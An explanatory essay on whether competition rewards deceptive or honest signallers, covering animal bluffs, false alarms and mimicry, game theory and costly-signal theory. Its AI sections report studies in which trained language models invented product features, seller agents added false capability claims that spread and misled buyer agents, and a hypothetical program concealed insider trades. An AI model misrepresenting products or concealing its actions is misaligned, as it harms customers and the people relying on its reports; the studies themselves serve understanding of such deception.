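# Does competition favour deceptive agents or honest ones? Evidence from animals, markets and AI systems

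## What does it mean for competition to favour deception or honesty?

Competition favours a behaviour when agents that show it win more often than their rivals and so become more common. Biologists have asked since the 1970s whether competition makes animal signals honest or deceptive, and economists ask a similar question about sellers. The question now extends to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce text) to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as writing sales pitches or buying goods.

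Suppose two shops each use an AI agent to sell the same watch case. One agent keeps to the manufacturer's description. The other adds that the case is soft silicone, which the manufacturer never said. The silicone claim comes from an experiment in *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), where a language model invented it after being trained on the reactions of simulated customers. Which agent will still be in use a year later?

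Competition could favour deception because a lie that makes a sale brings in as much money as a truth that does. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends this reasoning to AI in general and expects selfish systems to displace unselfish ones. Competition could instead favour honesty because deceived customers return the goods, warn others and buy elsewhere. A reply to Hendrycks on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, similarly argues that people will keep and recommend the AI systems that please them, and its writer does not look for ruthlessness in an assistant. *Evolving Deception* (2026), an experiment in which AI agents bid against each other for projects, put both arguments in its agents' instructions. Some agents were told that "strict adherence to the truth is a disadvantage", and others that "being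 caught will ruin your reputation". Each argument is surely right in some markets, so the dispute is over which markets those are and which kind AI systems are entering.

### How selection reaches AI systems

Selection determines which of the two sales agents wins. It needs variation (agents differ), differential success (some differences help an agent win) and copying (later agents resemble the winners). Hendrycks takes these conditions from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin and points out that none of them requires genes. In his example, Internet Explorer became known as slow and insecure, users left it, and Microsoft replaced it with Edge, a browser that uses the same underlying technology as its rival Chrome.

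Small advantages compound, so deception or honesty can spread without anyone intending it. Suppose one agent in ten makes up product features and the rest are honest. If companies copy the deceptive agents 10 per cent more often than the honest ones in each round, the deceptive agents make up half the population after about 23 rounds. If companies instead copy the honest agents 10 per cent more often, the deceptive share falls to about one in eighty over the same number of rounds.

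Selection acts on AI most directly through training, where variation, success and copying all happen inside one program. In El and Zou's basic procedure, a language model writes two pitches for one product, and twenty simulated customers, each with its own persona, say which they prefer. The researchers discard the losing pitch and adjust the model to produce more text like the winner. When El and Zou showed people pitches from one of their models before and after training, people preferred the trained model's text in 520 of 925 comparisons. The share of that model's pitches that an automated checker flagged as misrepresenting the product rose only from 2.28 to 2.60 per cent. Unless the checker missed a great deal, invented features explain very little of the gain, and the slight rise in misrepresentation was a by-product of training that rewarded better selling.

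Selection also works through the choices of customers and companies. A shop drops an agent whose sales disappoint; a software firm offers the model that its users like, and competitors imitate it. The Marginal Revolution post cites people's preference for GPT-4 over the older GPT-3.5 as an example. How far these choices favour honesty depends largely on whether the person who picks the agent is also the person it misleads. People who choose an assistant for themselves have good reason to drop one that deceives them, once they notice. The shop with the silicone pitch picks the agent, but its customers bear the loss, so the shop has no commercial reason to change anything until they complain or stay away.

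Finally, agents can select one another's behaviour through their dealings, with no retraining or human decision in between. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) built such a market from real software tools, ten that claim to fetch data from Amazon and ten that claim to do so from Instagram. AI buyers chose among the ten tools for a site by reading short descriptions. Each tool had an AI seller that wrote its description and was told only to get the tool picked more often. The seller could see every rival's description and how often buyers had picked each tool in the previous round. Sellers had no memory of earlier rounds, so successful wording survived only in the descriptions.

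### Signals, honesty and deception

A signal is an act or trait that evolved, or that its sender chose, because it changes what a receiver does. A frog's croak and a product description are both signals. A frog's body size is not a signal, even if other frogs respond to it, because it did not evolve to influence them.

A signal is honest when what the receiver takes it to show is true. The match is rarely perfect, so Searcy and Nowicki (2005), in *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, use the looser standard "honest on average", which means that receivers do better overall by attending to the signal than by ignoring it. How many false signals this standard allows depends on how much the receiver loses by responding to a false signal and by ignoring a true one. Suppose a bird loses 1 unit of food by fleeing from an alarm call and the equivalent of 20 by ignoring a real predator. The bird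 then does better by fleeing as long as more than one alarm in twenty is true.

Deception is giving a signal that misleads the receiver to the sender's benefit, whether or not the sender intends it. By Searcy and Nowicki's test, a signal is deceptive if the receiver responds to it in a way that benefits the sender and would be appropriate if the signal had its usual meaning, but what it usually means is not true this time. Low-ranking capuchin monkeys meet this test when they give a predator alarm with no predator near and get at the food while the dominant animals are distracted. So does the sales agent if a customer reads "silicone", buys the case and receives something else.

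Deception differs from error in that it benefits the sender. Searcy and Nowicki call an animal's false alarm an error if the animal gains nothing by it. *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) applies the biologists' definition to AI and uses the same criterion to distinguish deception from hallucination, the usual name for unfounded text that a model produces without gaining anything from the reader's response. If a sales agent names the wrong material for a product by mistake, the claim becomes deception in this sense once it wins sales. If the developer then trains on the winning pitches, the claim persists because it misleads.

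Biologists call this the functional sense of deception, which does not refer to beliefs or intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* flash the mating signal of another genus and eat the males that answer. Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, use this case to show that requiring intentions would exclude clear examples. They would also drop the requirement that the sender benefits, but it is worth keeping for a question about competition, since selection cannot favour a behaviour that brings its sender nothing. Searcy and Nowicki give a reason for leaving out intentions that bears more directly on selection, which is that the costs and benefits of a false alarm ought to be the same whether or not the caller can form an intention. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts the functional sense for language models because researchers have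 not settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to the models.

The functional sense is convenient, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the sender. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner will believe. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) uses this example to describe how a trained model could mislead. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a simpler case, a program in which one coin flip determines whether it trades on inside information and another determines whether it admits to the trade. In one run out of four it outputs a trade and a cover-up, though nothing in the program favours concealment.

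This is a good reason to be careful about inferring a model's goals from a misleading sentence. The mechanism behind the sentence matters less for which sales agent survives the year, because customers respond to the sentence without knowing what produced it. But the mechanism does help predict what the agent will do next. A system whose false statements depend on what it stands to gain may well lie in situations that its training never covered, whereas the coin-flipping program will go on concealing half of its trades whatever the reward.

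### The prisoner's dilemma and stable strategies

Whether a lie pays also depends on what everyone else is doing. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, has a standard minimal case in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents strike a bargain, and each then honours it or cheats without knowing what the other will do. In the one-shot version they never meet again. The payoffs to the agent in the left-hand column are conventionally these:

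| | Partner honours the bargain | Partner cheats |
|---|---|---|
| Agent honours the bargain | 3 | 0 |
| Agent cheats | 5 | 1 |

An agent scores higher by cheating whatever its partner does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the partner is honest, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner cheats. But two agents who both cheat get 1 each, less than the 3 each they would get if both were honest.

The same holds for a whole population that meets in random pairs. If a share *x* of the agents keep their bargains, an honest agent earns 3*x* on average and a cheat earns 5*x* + (1 − *x*), or 1 + 4*x*. The cheat always earns more, by 1 + *x*. If agents copy those who earn more, honesty therefore dies out, even though this lowers the average payoff from 3 towards 1.

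In other games, neither strategy always does better. Selection is frequency-dependent when a strategy's success depends on how common it is, as in the Hawk–Dove game described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory*. Two animals meet over food worth 2. Hawks fight for it, and losing a fight subtracts 4 from an animal's payoff, while Doves share with Doves and retreat from Hawks. A lone Hawk among Doves gets 2 while the Doves get 1, but a lone Dove among Hawks gets 0 while the Hawks average −1. Each type therefore does better when it is rare, and with these numbers they do equally well when half the animals are Hawks. False alarm calls plausibly behave like Hawks. A few of them scatter the listeners, but if they become too common the listeners stop moving.

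An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can invade. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price made the idea precise. If E(S, T) is the payoff to an agent that uses S against one that uses T, then S is stable when, for every alternative T, either E(S, S) is greater than E(T, S), or the two are equal and E(S, T) is greater than E(T, T). In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, cheating is stable because a lone honest agent among cheats earns 0 while the cheats earn 1. Honesty is not stable because a lone cheat among honest agents earns 5 while the honest agents earn 3. Neither pure Hawk nor pure Dove is stable in the example above.

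The one-shot prisoner's dilemma leaves out much of what restrains cheating in commerce. Its players cannot refuse a partner, know nothing of a partner's past and will not meet again. In the repeated game, the prospect of later dealings can make honesty the better strategy. The one-shot game is useful as a baseline for what selection does when nothing restrains cheats.

### Occurring, spreading and replacing

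People who argue about deceptive AI often have different claims in mind. Deception occurs if some agent gains by misleading another, and one well-documented case is enough to establish this. Deception spreads if its share of all signals grows, and showing this requires counts over time. Deception replaces honesty if honest signals nearly disappear, or become so rare that receivers no longer gain by attending to signals. Showing that a model will lie for a reward establishes only that deception occurs.

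Animal signals can be reliable on average even when some animals benefit from deception. Searcy and Nowicki (2019), in *Signal reliability and intraspecific deception*, expect signals to be reliable on average once evolution reaches an equilibrium, because receivers that lose by responding will stop responding. Princeton University Press, summarising the pair's earlier book, writes that the basic reliability of animal communication allows the clever deceiver to flourish.

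The tool market of Tang and colleagues separates the three claims among AI agents. With each of the five models they used as sellers, sellers added claims about data that their tools failed to return for more than half of the products or accounts tested. These false claims became more numerous as the rounds went on. With four of the models the growth stayed mild, because the seller's own sample of the tool's output supported most of the added claims. With the fifth, sellers copied the wording of the most popular tools whether or not their own tool could do the same, and the descriptions came to look alike.

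With the four milder models, buyer agents still picked tools that could answer their questions about as often as before. With the fifth, their success rate fell from 89 to about 30 per cent on the Amazon tools, close to the 28 per cent expected from random picks, and from 77 to 40 per cent on Instagram. These buyers had begun to choose tools by their position in the list. Sellers could lose even when buyers did not. In seven of the ten combinations of model and platform, the most capable tool's share of choices fell by at least ten percentage points.

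Tang and colleagues hid vendors' names and usage counts from the buyers and gave the buyers a fresh session for every question, so that they would choose on descriptions alone. This also meant that no seller could build or lose a reputation, so the warning about a ruined reputation did not apply in that market.

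## How often do animals send dishonest signals?

Tang and colleagues could check the claims in their tool market against the data that each tool returned. Biologists seldom have such a record when they count false signals in the wild. They rely on behaviour whose honest and dishonest forms a human observer can tell apart, even though the animals often cannot, and there are few good cases. The counts also measure different things, so the meaning of each rate depends on what the researchers counted and what they divided it by.

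### Bluffs, false alarms and dodges

A male fiddler crab has one very large claw, which he waves at females and uses to threaten and fight other males over burrows. If he loses it, he grows a replacement that reaches a similar length but has less muscle. In *Dishonest signalling in a fiddler crab*, Backwell, Christy and colleagues (2000) believed the regrown claw was the first known dishonest signal that males commonly use both to attract mates and to fight rivals.

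Lailvaux, Reaney and Backwell (2008), in *Dishonest signalling of fighting ability and multiple performance traits*, studied a related species near Darwin in northern Australia. They put the share of males with regrown claws at about 7.4 per cent, citing Reaney et al. (2008), compared with about 10 to 45 per cent in other fiddler crab populations. They also found that regrown claws closed with less force than original ones of the same size, so a regrown claw conceals a weaker grip. Males with bigger claws had a stronger grip and were harder to drag from a tunnel, even after allowing for body size, but only if their claws were original.

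The bluff worked better in attack than in defence. Crabs without a burrow won 6 of 98 fights against residents when both had original claws, and 6 of 44 when the challenger's claw was regrown, a difference that could be due to chance. But residents with regrown claws kept their burrows in only 24 of 34 fights, against 92 of 98 for residents with original claws. Lailvaux and colleagues suggest this is because a wandering crab can pick opponents it is likely to beat, whereas a resident has to face any challenger.

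Mantis shrimps bluff for a shorter time. They live in cavities and defend them with club-like limbs, but after moulting they are too soft to hurt a hard-shelled intruder. A 1983 paper by Steger and Caldwell, summarised by Mykietiak (2009) in *Best Annotated Bibliography 2009*, described how soft animals bluff by giving the usual threat display anyway. According to *Stomatopod Biology*, a guide to these animals, newly moulted residents in experiments bluffed more against intruders of their own size or smaller and commonly abandoned the cavity to much larger ones. A bluffer that is attacked is far more likely to be injured or killed than an animal that flees at once. Dawkins and Guilford (1991), in *The corruption of honest signalling*, point out that the length of the moult limits this kind of deception. At any moment, the bluffers cannot outnumber the soft animals.

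The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, gives both true and false alarms. It follows meerkats and birds called pied babblers, and gives an alarm when it sees a predator. When one of them finds a large item of food, the drongo may also give an alarm with no predator near and take what the fleeing animal drops. Flower et al. (2014) watched 64 drongos in the Kalahari for 847.5 hours and saw 688 attempted thefts, about one every 74 minutes. Stolen food made up 23 per cent of what the drongos ate, by mass. National Geographic's *The bird that cries hawk* reported that about half of the thefts in an earlier study, of 50 drongos over eleven months, involved a false alarm. Flower et al. do not report what share of all drongo alarms are false, which a babbler would need to know to judge how far to trust one.

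The most complete count comes from mice. D'Isa, Parsons and colleagues (2024), in *Catch me if you can*, filmed wild mice for a total of seven months as they visited boxes baited with chocolate cream beside a forest outside Warsaw. Each box had one pipe as both entrance and exit. Sometimes a mouse in the box hid beside the opening, kept still while its pursuer ran past, and then escaped through the pipe. Black-striped mice did this in 21 of 143 encounters (14.7 per cent). The rate was 10.7 per cent (13 of 121) when the other mouse was also black-striped and 36.4 per cent (8 of 22) when it was another species, usually the larger, dominant yellow-necked mouse.

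Five raters scored the videos and almost always agreed, so the classification is repeatable. It is doubtful that the rate would hold elsewhere. In a box with one exit, a mouse can avoid a fight only by dodging, and the raters counted a dodge even if the mouse only moved aside and hid. The dodgers probably numbered only 12 to 15 individuals. Hiding is also hard to class as a signal, because it works by giving the pursuer nothing to respond to. The 14.7 per cent is therefore better read as a rate of deceptive escape than of dishonest signalling.

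### How many false signals can a receiver tolerate?

None of these rates shows by itself whether the receivers should stop listening. That depends on what is at stake for them. Let *p* be the share of signals that are true, G the receiver's gain from heeding a true signal, and L its loss from heeding a false one, both compared with ignoring the signal. A receiver that heeds every signal then earns on average

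*p*G − (1 − *p*)L

This is greater than zero, and heeding beats ignoring, when *p* exceeds L/(G + L).

In the earlier alarm-call example, G is 19 (the 20 that fleeing saves, minus the 1 lost by fleeing) and L is 1, so the threshold is again one in twenty. If G rises to 100 and L stays at 1, the threshold falls to 1/101, and the bird does better to flee even if almost all the alarms are false. If G equals L, at least half the signals must be true. If L is ten times G, at least ten in eleven must be true.

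This explains why so many of the known lies are alarm calls. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) also attribute deceptive warning calls to the high risk of ignoring a warning. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* makes the same point about babblers, which tolerate false alarms from drongos because the true ones help them defend themselves against predators.

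Searcy and Nowicki call a signal "honest on average" whenever receivers gain by attending to it. The rule also exposes a weakness in this usage, because an alarm system in which 99 calls in 100 are false would count as honest if receivers still gained by heeding it. Dawkins and Guilford had already objected that this trivialises honesty, since the word would cover systems full of cheating, and they seem right about the word. The threshold determines when a signal is worth heeding, not whether most signals are true.

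Receivers can judge each type of signal separately. Flower et al. played three alarms, twenty minutes apart, to each of 22 babblers that had been given food. When all three were the same call, the babblers went back to feeding sooner after the third. When the third was a different call, they stayed off their food as long as before. Wild drongos take advantage of this by varying their alarms. Each has between 9 and 32 alarm calls, many of them copied from other species. In 151 repeated attempts on the same target, the drongos changed their call about three-quarters of the time. They were more likely to change after a failure, and those that changed stole the food more often than those that repeated the call. A babbler that discounts each type of call separately therefore underestimates how often the drongo is lying.

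Siberian jays respond more strongly to warnings from some callers than from others. Neighbours that intrude on a territory sometimes give a warning when no predator is present in order to get at food. Cunha and Griesser played recorded warnings to breeding birds, which fled sooner and stayed away longer if the caller had once belonged to their group than if it was a neighbour or a stranger. Capuchin monkeys may judge warnings by the situation. Wheeler and Hammerschmidt (2012) note in *Proximate Factors Underpinning Receiver Responses to Deceptive False Alarm Calls* that the monkeys frequently ignore alarms given over contested food.

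### Mimicry between species

Dishonesty has to be measured differently for mimics because every member of a mimic species may send the false signal. A harmless insect that looks like a wasp carries its false warning for life, so the rate of dishonest signalling within its species is 100 per cent. For a predator, the relevant figure is the share of mimics among all the prey that look alike, which depends on the numbers of both mimics and wasps.

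Biologists call harmless prey that resemble toxic prey Batesian mimics, and the toxic species their models. Predators learn to avoid the shared pattern by tasting models, and each mimic they eat weakens that aversion. Suppose a predator skips the next ten prey with the pattern after attacking a toxic one, but attacks the next one after a harmless one. If a share *m* of these prey are mimics, the predator meets on average 1 + 10(1 − *m*) of them for each one it attacks. The chance that it attacks any of these prey it meets, model or mimic, is therefore 1 in 10 when one in ten is a mimic, 1 in 6 when half are, and 1 in 2 when nine in ten are.

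The receiver's rule gives the proportion of toxic prey below which a predator no longer benefits from avoiding a pattern. For the predator, G is the poisoning it escapes and L is the meal it forgoes. If a poisoning does nine times as much harm as a meal does good, the predator should avoid the pattern as long as more than one in ten of its bearers is toxic. Dawkins and Guilford describe Batesian mimics as persisting at low frequencies, but this calculation suggests that mimics of a sufficiently dangerous model could outnumber it. They argue from what receivers lose by sampling and give no counts of mimics and models.

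Other mimics imitate something the receiver wants. *Photuris* fireflies imitate a mate's flashes, and an anglerfish's lure looks like food. Responding can kill the receiver, so L is large, the threshold is high, and genuine signals have to be common for a response to be worthwhile. If answering a false flash would kill him, a male firefly should answer only when real females send most of the flashes he sees, unless he has little chance of mating otherwise.

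The European cuckoo lays eggs that match those of its host in size and colour. A host that throws out one of its own eggs loses only that egg, while a host that hatches a cuckoo can lose the rest of its brood. If the rest of the brood is four eggs, the host should accept every matching egg as long as more than four in five are its own. Cuckoos can therefore keep succeeding only while they are fairly rare.

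Counting mimics by appearance can overstate how often animals deceive, because a resemblance may not fool anyone. The African cuckoo lays its eggs in the nests of drongos and looks like a hawk, which might be expected to frighten them. But when researchers put model hawks and model cuckoos at drongo nests, the drongos responded to both the same way. *Aggressive hosts are undeterred by a cuckoo's hawk mimicry* reports no advantage to the cuckoo from its resemblance, and suggests that the drongos may have been treating hawks as cuckoos.

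### Why receivers seldom check

Dawkins and Guilford argue that checking whether a signal is true usually takes a receiver too much time or energy, or puts it in too much danger. A red deer stag can learn how strong a rival is only by roaring at full rate himself until the rival does the same, and both may end up exhausted. A female who judges males by how long they display has to stand and watch, which takes time and may expose her to predators. Displays that take a lot of time or energy to give often take a lot to assess, for the same reason.

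Both sides therefore gain by using a signal that takes less effort, such as a patch of plumage that marks high rank. Dawkins and Guilford call such signals conventional, because nothing physical ties them to the quality they stand for. A weak stag cannot roar at a high rate for long, but a weak bird could grow the plumage. The only deterrent is that other birds sometimes test the signal by challenging its owner.

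Their argument can be restated using the receiver's rule. Suppose that checking a signal reduces the receiver's payoff by *k* and always reveals the truth. A receiver that checks every signal earns *p*G − *k*, since it never acts on a false one. Checking is better than heeding every signal when (1 − *p*)L is greater than *k*, or when the false share exceeds *k*/L. If G and L are both 10 and *k* is 1, receivers should start checking once more than 10 per cent of signals are false. If *k* is 4, the threshold is 40 per cent. Above the threshold, bluffers get caught and become rarer, until receivers stop checking and bluffing becomes worthwhile again.

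This fits a finding that Dawkins and Guilford cite from the biologist Sievert Rohwer. Birds were more likely to respect badges of rank when food was scattered than when it lay in clumps. A bird that gives way to a bluffer over a scattered seed loses very little (L is small), so checking is rarely worthwhile.

Bluffers also need honest senders. Challenging a threatening animal is dangerous only because some animals that threaten can really fight. *The evolution of signaling and monitoring in plant–fungal networks* (Scott, Kiers and West, 2025) models a case without honest senders. Fungi in the soil connect neighbouring plants, and a plant under attack could in principle warn the others. But its neighbours are also its competitors, so honest warnings do not evolve in the model. False warnings can spread for a time because they make competitors waste resources on defence, but the neighbours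 then evolve to ignore them.

### Can bluffers and honest senders coexist for good?

Game theorists have asked whether a mixture of honest and dishonest senders can be an end state of evolution or only a temporary stage. *When honesty and cheating pay off* (Számadó, 2017) builds on a game devised by the biologist Magnus Enquist. Two animals want the same resource. Each is strong or weak and knows its own strength but not the other's. Each can give one of two signals, a threat or a non-threat, and giving a signal does not itself lower its payoff. Strong animals threaten, and attack any opponent that threatens back. Honest weak animals give the non-threat and retreat from threats. Bluffers are weak animals that threaten, then run if the opponent threatens too.

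The table gives a weak animal's average payoffs under the rules of an early version of Számadó's model. The numbers are illustrative. The resource is worth 10, a fight between two weak animals lowers each one's payoff by 4, and an attack by a strong animal lowers a weak one's payoff by 7.

| | Opponent is strong | Opponent is weak and honest | Opponent is a bluffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak and honest | 0 | 1 | 0 |
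| Bluffer | −7 | 10 | 1 |

Suppose half of all animals are strong and a share *x* of the weak ones bluff. An honest weak animal then has an average payoff of 0.5 − 0.5*x*, and a bluffer has 1.5 − 4.5*x*. Bluffers do better when they are rare, but their advantage shrinks as bluffing spreads and disappears when *x* is one quarter. At that point, one threat in five is false. If an attack by a strong animal lowers the victim's payoff by 9 or more instead of 7, bluffing never does better than honesty and every threat is true.

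Helgesen and colleagues, following earlier work by Hamblin and Hurd, argued that Számadó had allowed too few strategies, and reported that no mixture with bluffers evolved in their simulations. Számadó then reran his own simulations with the full set of strategies. Honest and mixed populations both evolved, and did so more readily when the simulation began with a few strategies than with a random assortment. The range of costs also affected the results. A random start is a poor model for animals whose ancestors were already signalling, which supports Számadó, but his result does depend on the strategies a population starts with.

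The University of Rochester describes a model of mantis shrimp contests, by Eldridge Adams and Michael Mesterton-Gibbons, in which bluffing is part of a stable system of communication. *Stomatopod Biology* adds that animals of medium strength do not display at all, because displaying is too risky for them. In a later model, described in *The evolution of honest and dishonest signals of fighting ability*, both kinds of signal evolved to exaggerated sizes, but honest ones grew larger because they also served as weapons.

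These models show that honest and false threats can persist together. They can't be used to estimate how common false threats typically are, because a modest change in the assumed fitness loss from an attack reduces their share from one in five to none.

### Why there is no overall figure

Field counts can underestimate dishonesty because observers don't detect every false signal. Backwell and colleagues note that theory predicts occasional cheating in most signalling systems, yet biologists know of few natural examples, perhaps because natural selection favours cheats that are hard to detect. Researchers could count regrown claws because these are visibly more slender than the originals, but they would mistake a bluff with no visible sign for an honest signal.

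Observers can also mistake honest signals for dishonest ones. *Do golden snub-nosed monkeys use deceptive alarm calls during competition for food?* found that the monkeys gave more apparently false alarms when competition for food was high. But the paper notes that the call may be a general alert or a cry of distress, in which case it may not have been false. The observers were also more likely to miss calls made away from the feeding site, which affects any comparison between the two places.

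Sometimes signals don't divide clearly into honest and dishonest ones. For *The influence of the post-autotomy regeneration of a sexual trait*, Ribeiro, Farías and colleagues (2024) dug 259 male fiddler crabs of a South American species out of the mud, so that they wouldn't sample only active ones. The claws ranged continuously from robust to slender, so any percentage of dishonest claws in that species would depend on where the researcher drew the line.

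Published rates are also biased upwards, because journals and newspapers are more likely to report a bird that gives false alarms than a species in which a season of observation found no deception. In the mouse study, yellow-necked mice dodged in only 1 of 64 encounters. Low rates like this go unreported, and this one was published because black-striped mice in the same boxes did something remarkable.

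Undetected lies make the published rates too low, and selective publication makes them too high. Nobody has measured either effect, so there is no reason to assume that they cancel. There appears to be no overall estimate of how many animal signals are dishonest. Averaging the known cases would not produce one, because the crab figure is a share of males, the drongo figure a share of thefts and the mouse figure a share of encounters in a box. Dawkins and Guilford predicted from the cost of checking signals that dishonest ones "will be widespread". To test this, researchers would need to sample signals without first looking for deception, and then check whether each one was true.

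## Does a signal have to be costly to be honest?

If receivers seldom check signals, as Dawkins and Guilford argue, something else has to stop weak animals from sending the signals of strong ones. Lying has to leave the liar worse off, but an honest sender can bear a much smaller cost than a liar would, or none at all. For decades most biologists thought that honest signals were costly to produce and that this cost kept them honest, which is partly right.

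### How the handicap principle became the standard explanation

In 1975 the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed an explanation for ornaments such as the peacock's train, which seemed to make survival harder. Charles Darwin had treated such ornaments as compromises, in which a male risks an earlier death for more mates. Zahavi thought the ornament worked because of the risk. He argued that a male that has survived with a long train must be of high quality, so a female that prefers long trains gets a good father for her young. He later extended this idea to all communication and called it the handicap principle. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace its history and quote a later summary of it, that "in order to be reliable, signals have to be costly".

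Many biologists rejected Zahavi's idea at first. Richard Dawkins remarked that by the same logic evolution should favour males with only one leg and one eye. John Maynard Smith pointed out that a choosy female's sons inherit their father's handicap as well as his quality, and that the quality might not make up for the handicap. Three early models, one of them his own, did not support Zahavi's argument.

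Zahavi answered in 1977 with a two-page letter that proposed a rather different idea. He now suggested that males adjust the size of their display to their condition, because a display of a given size costs a weak male more than a strong one. Weak males grow small ornaments because large ones would cost them more than they gain, so the theory no longer needs a test that kills them.

Alan Grafen put this into mathematics in 1990. In his worked example, a male of quality *q* (a number between 0 and 1) that displays with strength *a* survives with probability *q*ᵃ. If a male of quality 0.9 raises his display from 1 to 2, his chance of survival falls from 0.9 to 0.81, a loss of one tenth. For a male of quality 0.5, the same increase cuts it from 0.5 to 0.25, a loss of half. Stronger displays win more matings, but extra display stops being worth the risk at a lower level for the weak male, so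 females can infer quality from the display.

Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that honest signalling between parties with conflicting interests requires waste. Maynard Smith apologised to Zahavi publicly at a Royal Society meeting, Dawkins revised his view in the second edition of his book, and textbooks adopted the principle.

Penn and Számadó argue that nearly everyone, Grafen included, misread the model. Its equations require the marginal cost, which is the extra cost of making a signal slightly stronger, to be higher for weak males. They do not set the total cost to an honest male. Honest males bear a cost in Grafen's example because he chose a formula in which any display lowers survival. Penn and Számadó accept that this may be realistic for many ornaments, but they object to treating it as a law of communication. They regard the model as support for the letter of 1977,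 not for the handicap principle.

They also think Maynard Smith's objection is still open. In Grafen's companion model of mating, a male's quality came from his environment, so the model could not show whether good genes make up for an inherited handicap. As far as they knew, only one later study had addressed the problem. In it, Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson found that honest signalling was stable only if females did not bear the cost of the males' advertising.

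### The cost of lying

The condition for honesty can be derived without any biology. Suppose that a sender gains B if the receiver believes its signal, that giving the signal costs an honest sender *h*, and that giving it falsely costs a dishonest sender *d*. All three are measured in the same units, such as offspring or money. An honest sender does better by signalling if B − *h* is greater than zero, and a dishonest one does better by keeping quiet if B − *d* is less than zero. Both hold when

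*h* < B < *d*

The table applies this to four cases in which being believed is worth 10.

| Cost to honest sender (*h*) | Cost to liar (*d*) | Honest sender's gain from signalling | Liar's gain from signalling | Who signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | −5 | Honest senders only |
| 0 | 15 | 10 | −5 | Honest senders only |
| 2 | 2 | 8 | 8 | Everyone |
| 12 | 15 | −2 | −5 | Nobody |

When *h* falls from 2 to 0, the liar's incentives do not change, so the signal is as reliable as before. When *d* falls to 2, every sender signals and receivers learn nothing, although each sender still bears a cost. An honest sender's cost matters only in that it has to stay below B. The threat game in the previous section had the same structure, since threats were free for strong animals and only the risk of attack deterred bluffers.

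Differences in how much senders benefit can also keep signals honest. Suppose that begging lowers any chick's fitness by 5 units, because the noise attracts predators, and that the food it brings adds 10 units for a hungry chick and 3 for a well-fed one. The hungry chick gains 5 by begging and the fed one loses 2, so only hungry chicks beg. In this case honesty does depend on the harm from begging, because without it the fed chick would beg too. The biologist Charles Godfray built a well-known model on this difference in benefits.

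Economists reached the same condition before biologists did. In Michael Spence's 1973 job-market model, employers cannot see how able an applicant is, but less able applicants need more time, money and effort to earn a degree. If the higher salary a degree brings is worth the effort to able applicants and not to the others, a degree identifies the able ones, even if they learned nothing useful while earning it. Spence remarked that employers cannot use a signal to tell applicants apart unless its cost is lower for the more productive ones. Grafen thought the economists' models were fundamentally different from his own, but Penn and Számadó consider Spence's nearly identical to it.

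A signalling trade-off is the balance between what a signal gains its sender and what it costs. Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, propose that biologists should explain honesty by differences in this trade-off and stop talking about costly signals. The theory also covers dishonesty. If the trade-off is the same for honest and dishonest senders, both will send the signal. For example, an edible butterfly may be able to grow a warning pattern as easily as a toxic one, in which case the trade-off doesn't keep the pattern honest. The trade-off can also change during an animal's life. An ornament that shortens life matters less to an animal that will soon die anyway, so the theory predicts that animals with poor survival prospects will invest more in sexual signals. Many studies support this prediction, though not all do.

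### A general model and an experiment

The condition above allows only one signal and two kinds of sender. In nature a chick can beg a little or a lot, and hunger comes in degrees. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, worked out the general case. A sender requests an amount *z* of something that the receiver controls, such as food. The receiver does best to give an amount *z*₀, which depends on the sender's true state, and the sender would like more. The model adds a trade-off to the sender's benefit so that asking for *z*₀ becomes the sender's best choice too. Near that point the sender's payoff is approximately

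B(*z*₀) + D − ε(*z* − *z*₀)²

B(*z*₀) is the benefit the honest request brings, D is what the sender loses or gains by the act of making it, and ε is any positive number. The expression is largest when *z* equals *z*₀, whatever the value of D. Suppose parents do best to give a certain chick 5 units of food, and each unit is worth 4 to the chick. For honesty to be the chick's best choice, asking for 6 units must cost it over 4 more than asking for 5. This holds whether asking for 5 costs the chick 3, costs nothing or even benefits it.

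Számadó and colleagues conclude that honest signals can have any cost, including a negative one. They show that for any benefit, a trade-off can be constructed that keeps senders honest, but not that real animals face such a trade-off. The expression also compares the honest request only with requests close to it. A sender that could decline to signal would do so if the honest signal cost more than it brought in, which is why *h* has to be less than B in the simple version.

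*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) provides some evidence that people respond to the trade-off. In its experiment, 196 students in Budapest played a game in which a computer made some of them receivers and the others senders of high or low quality. Only the sender knew their own quality. The sender chose one of two meaningless symbols, and the receiver saw it and then gave or refused a prize. Senders of both kinds earned 1,200 Hungarian forints if they got the prize. Receivers earned the same for giving it to a high-quality sender or refusing it to a low-quality one.

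The researchers varied how much more the "high" symbol cost than the other symbol. Separately, they varied whether a high-quality sender paid 100 forints for the high symbol, paid nothing or received 100. This made nine versions of the game, and each group played three of them, with twenty rounds per version.

| Extra cost of the high symbol | Senders whose symbol matched their quality | Receivers who decided correctly |
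|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 48% |
| 1,500 forints for every sender | 56% | 52% |
| 200 for high-quality senders, 1,500 for low-quality ones | 71% | 58% |

Only the last row meets the condition for honesty, since the prize of 1,200 lies between 200 and 1,500. It is also the only row in which receivers did better than they would have by guessing. Changing the price of the high symbol for high-quality senders made no significant difference. Symbols matched the sender's quality 59 per cent of the time when these senders received 100 forints for using it, 57 per cent when it was free and 60 per cent when it cost them 100. In the most honest of the nine versions, high-quality senders were paid to use the high symbol.

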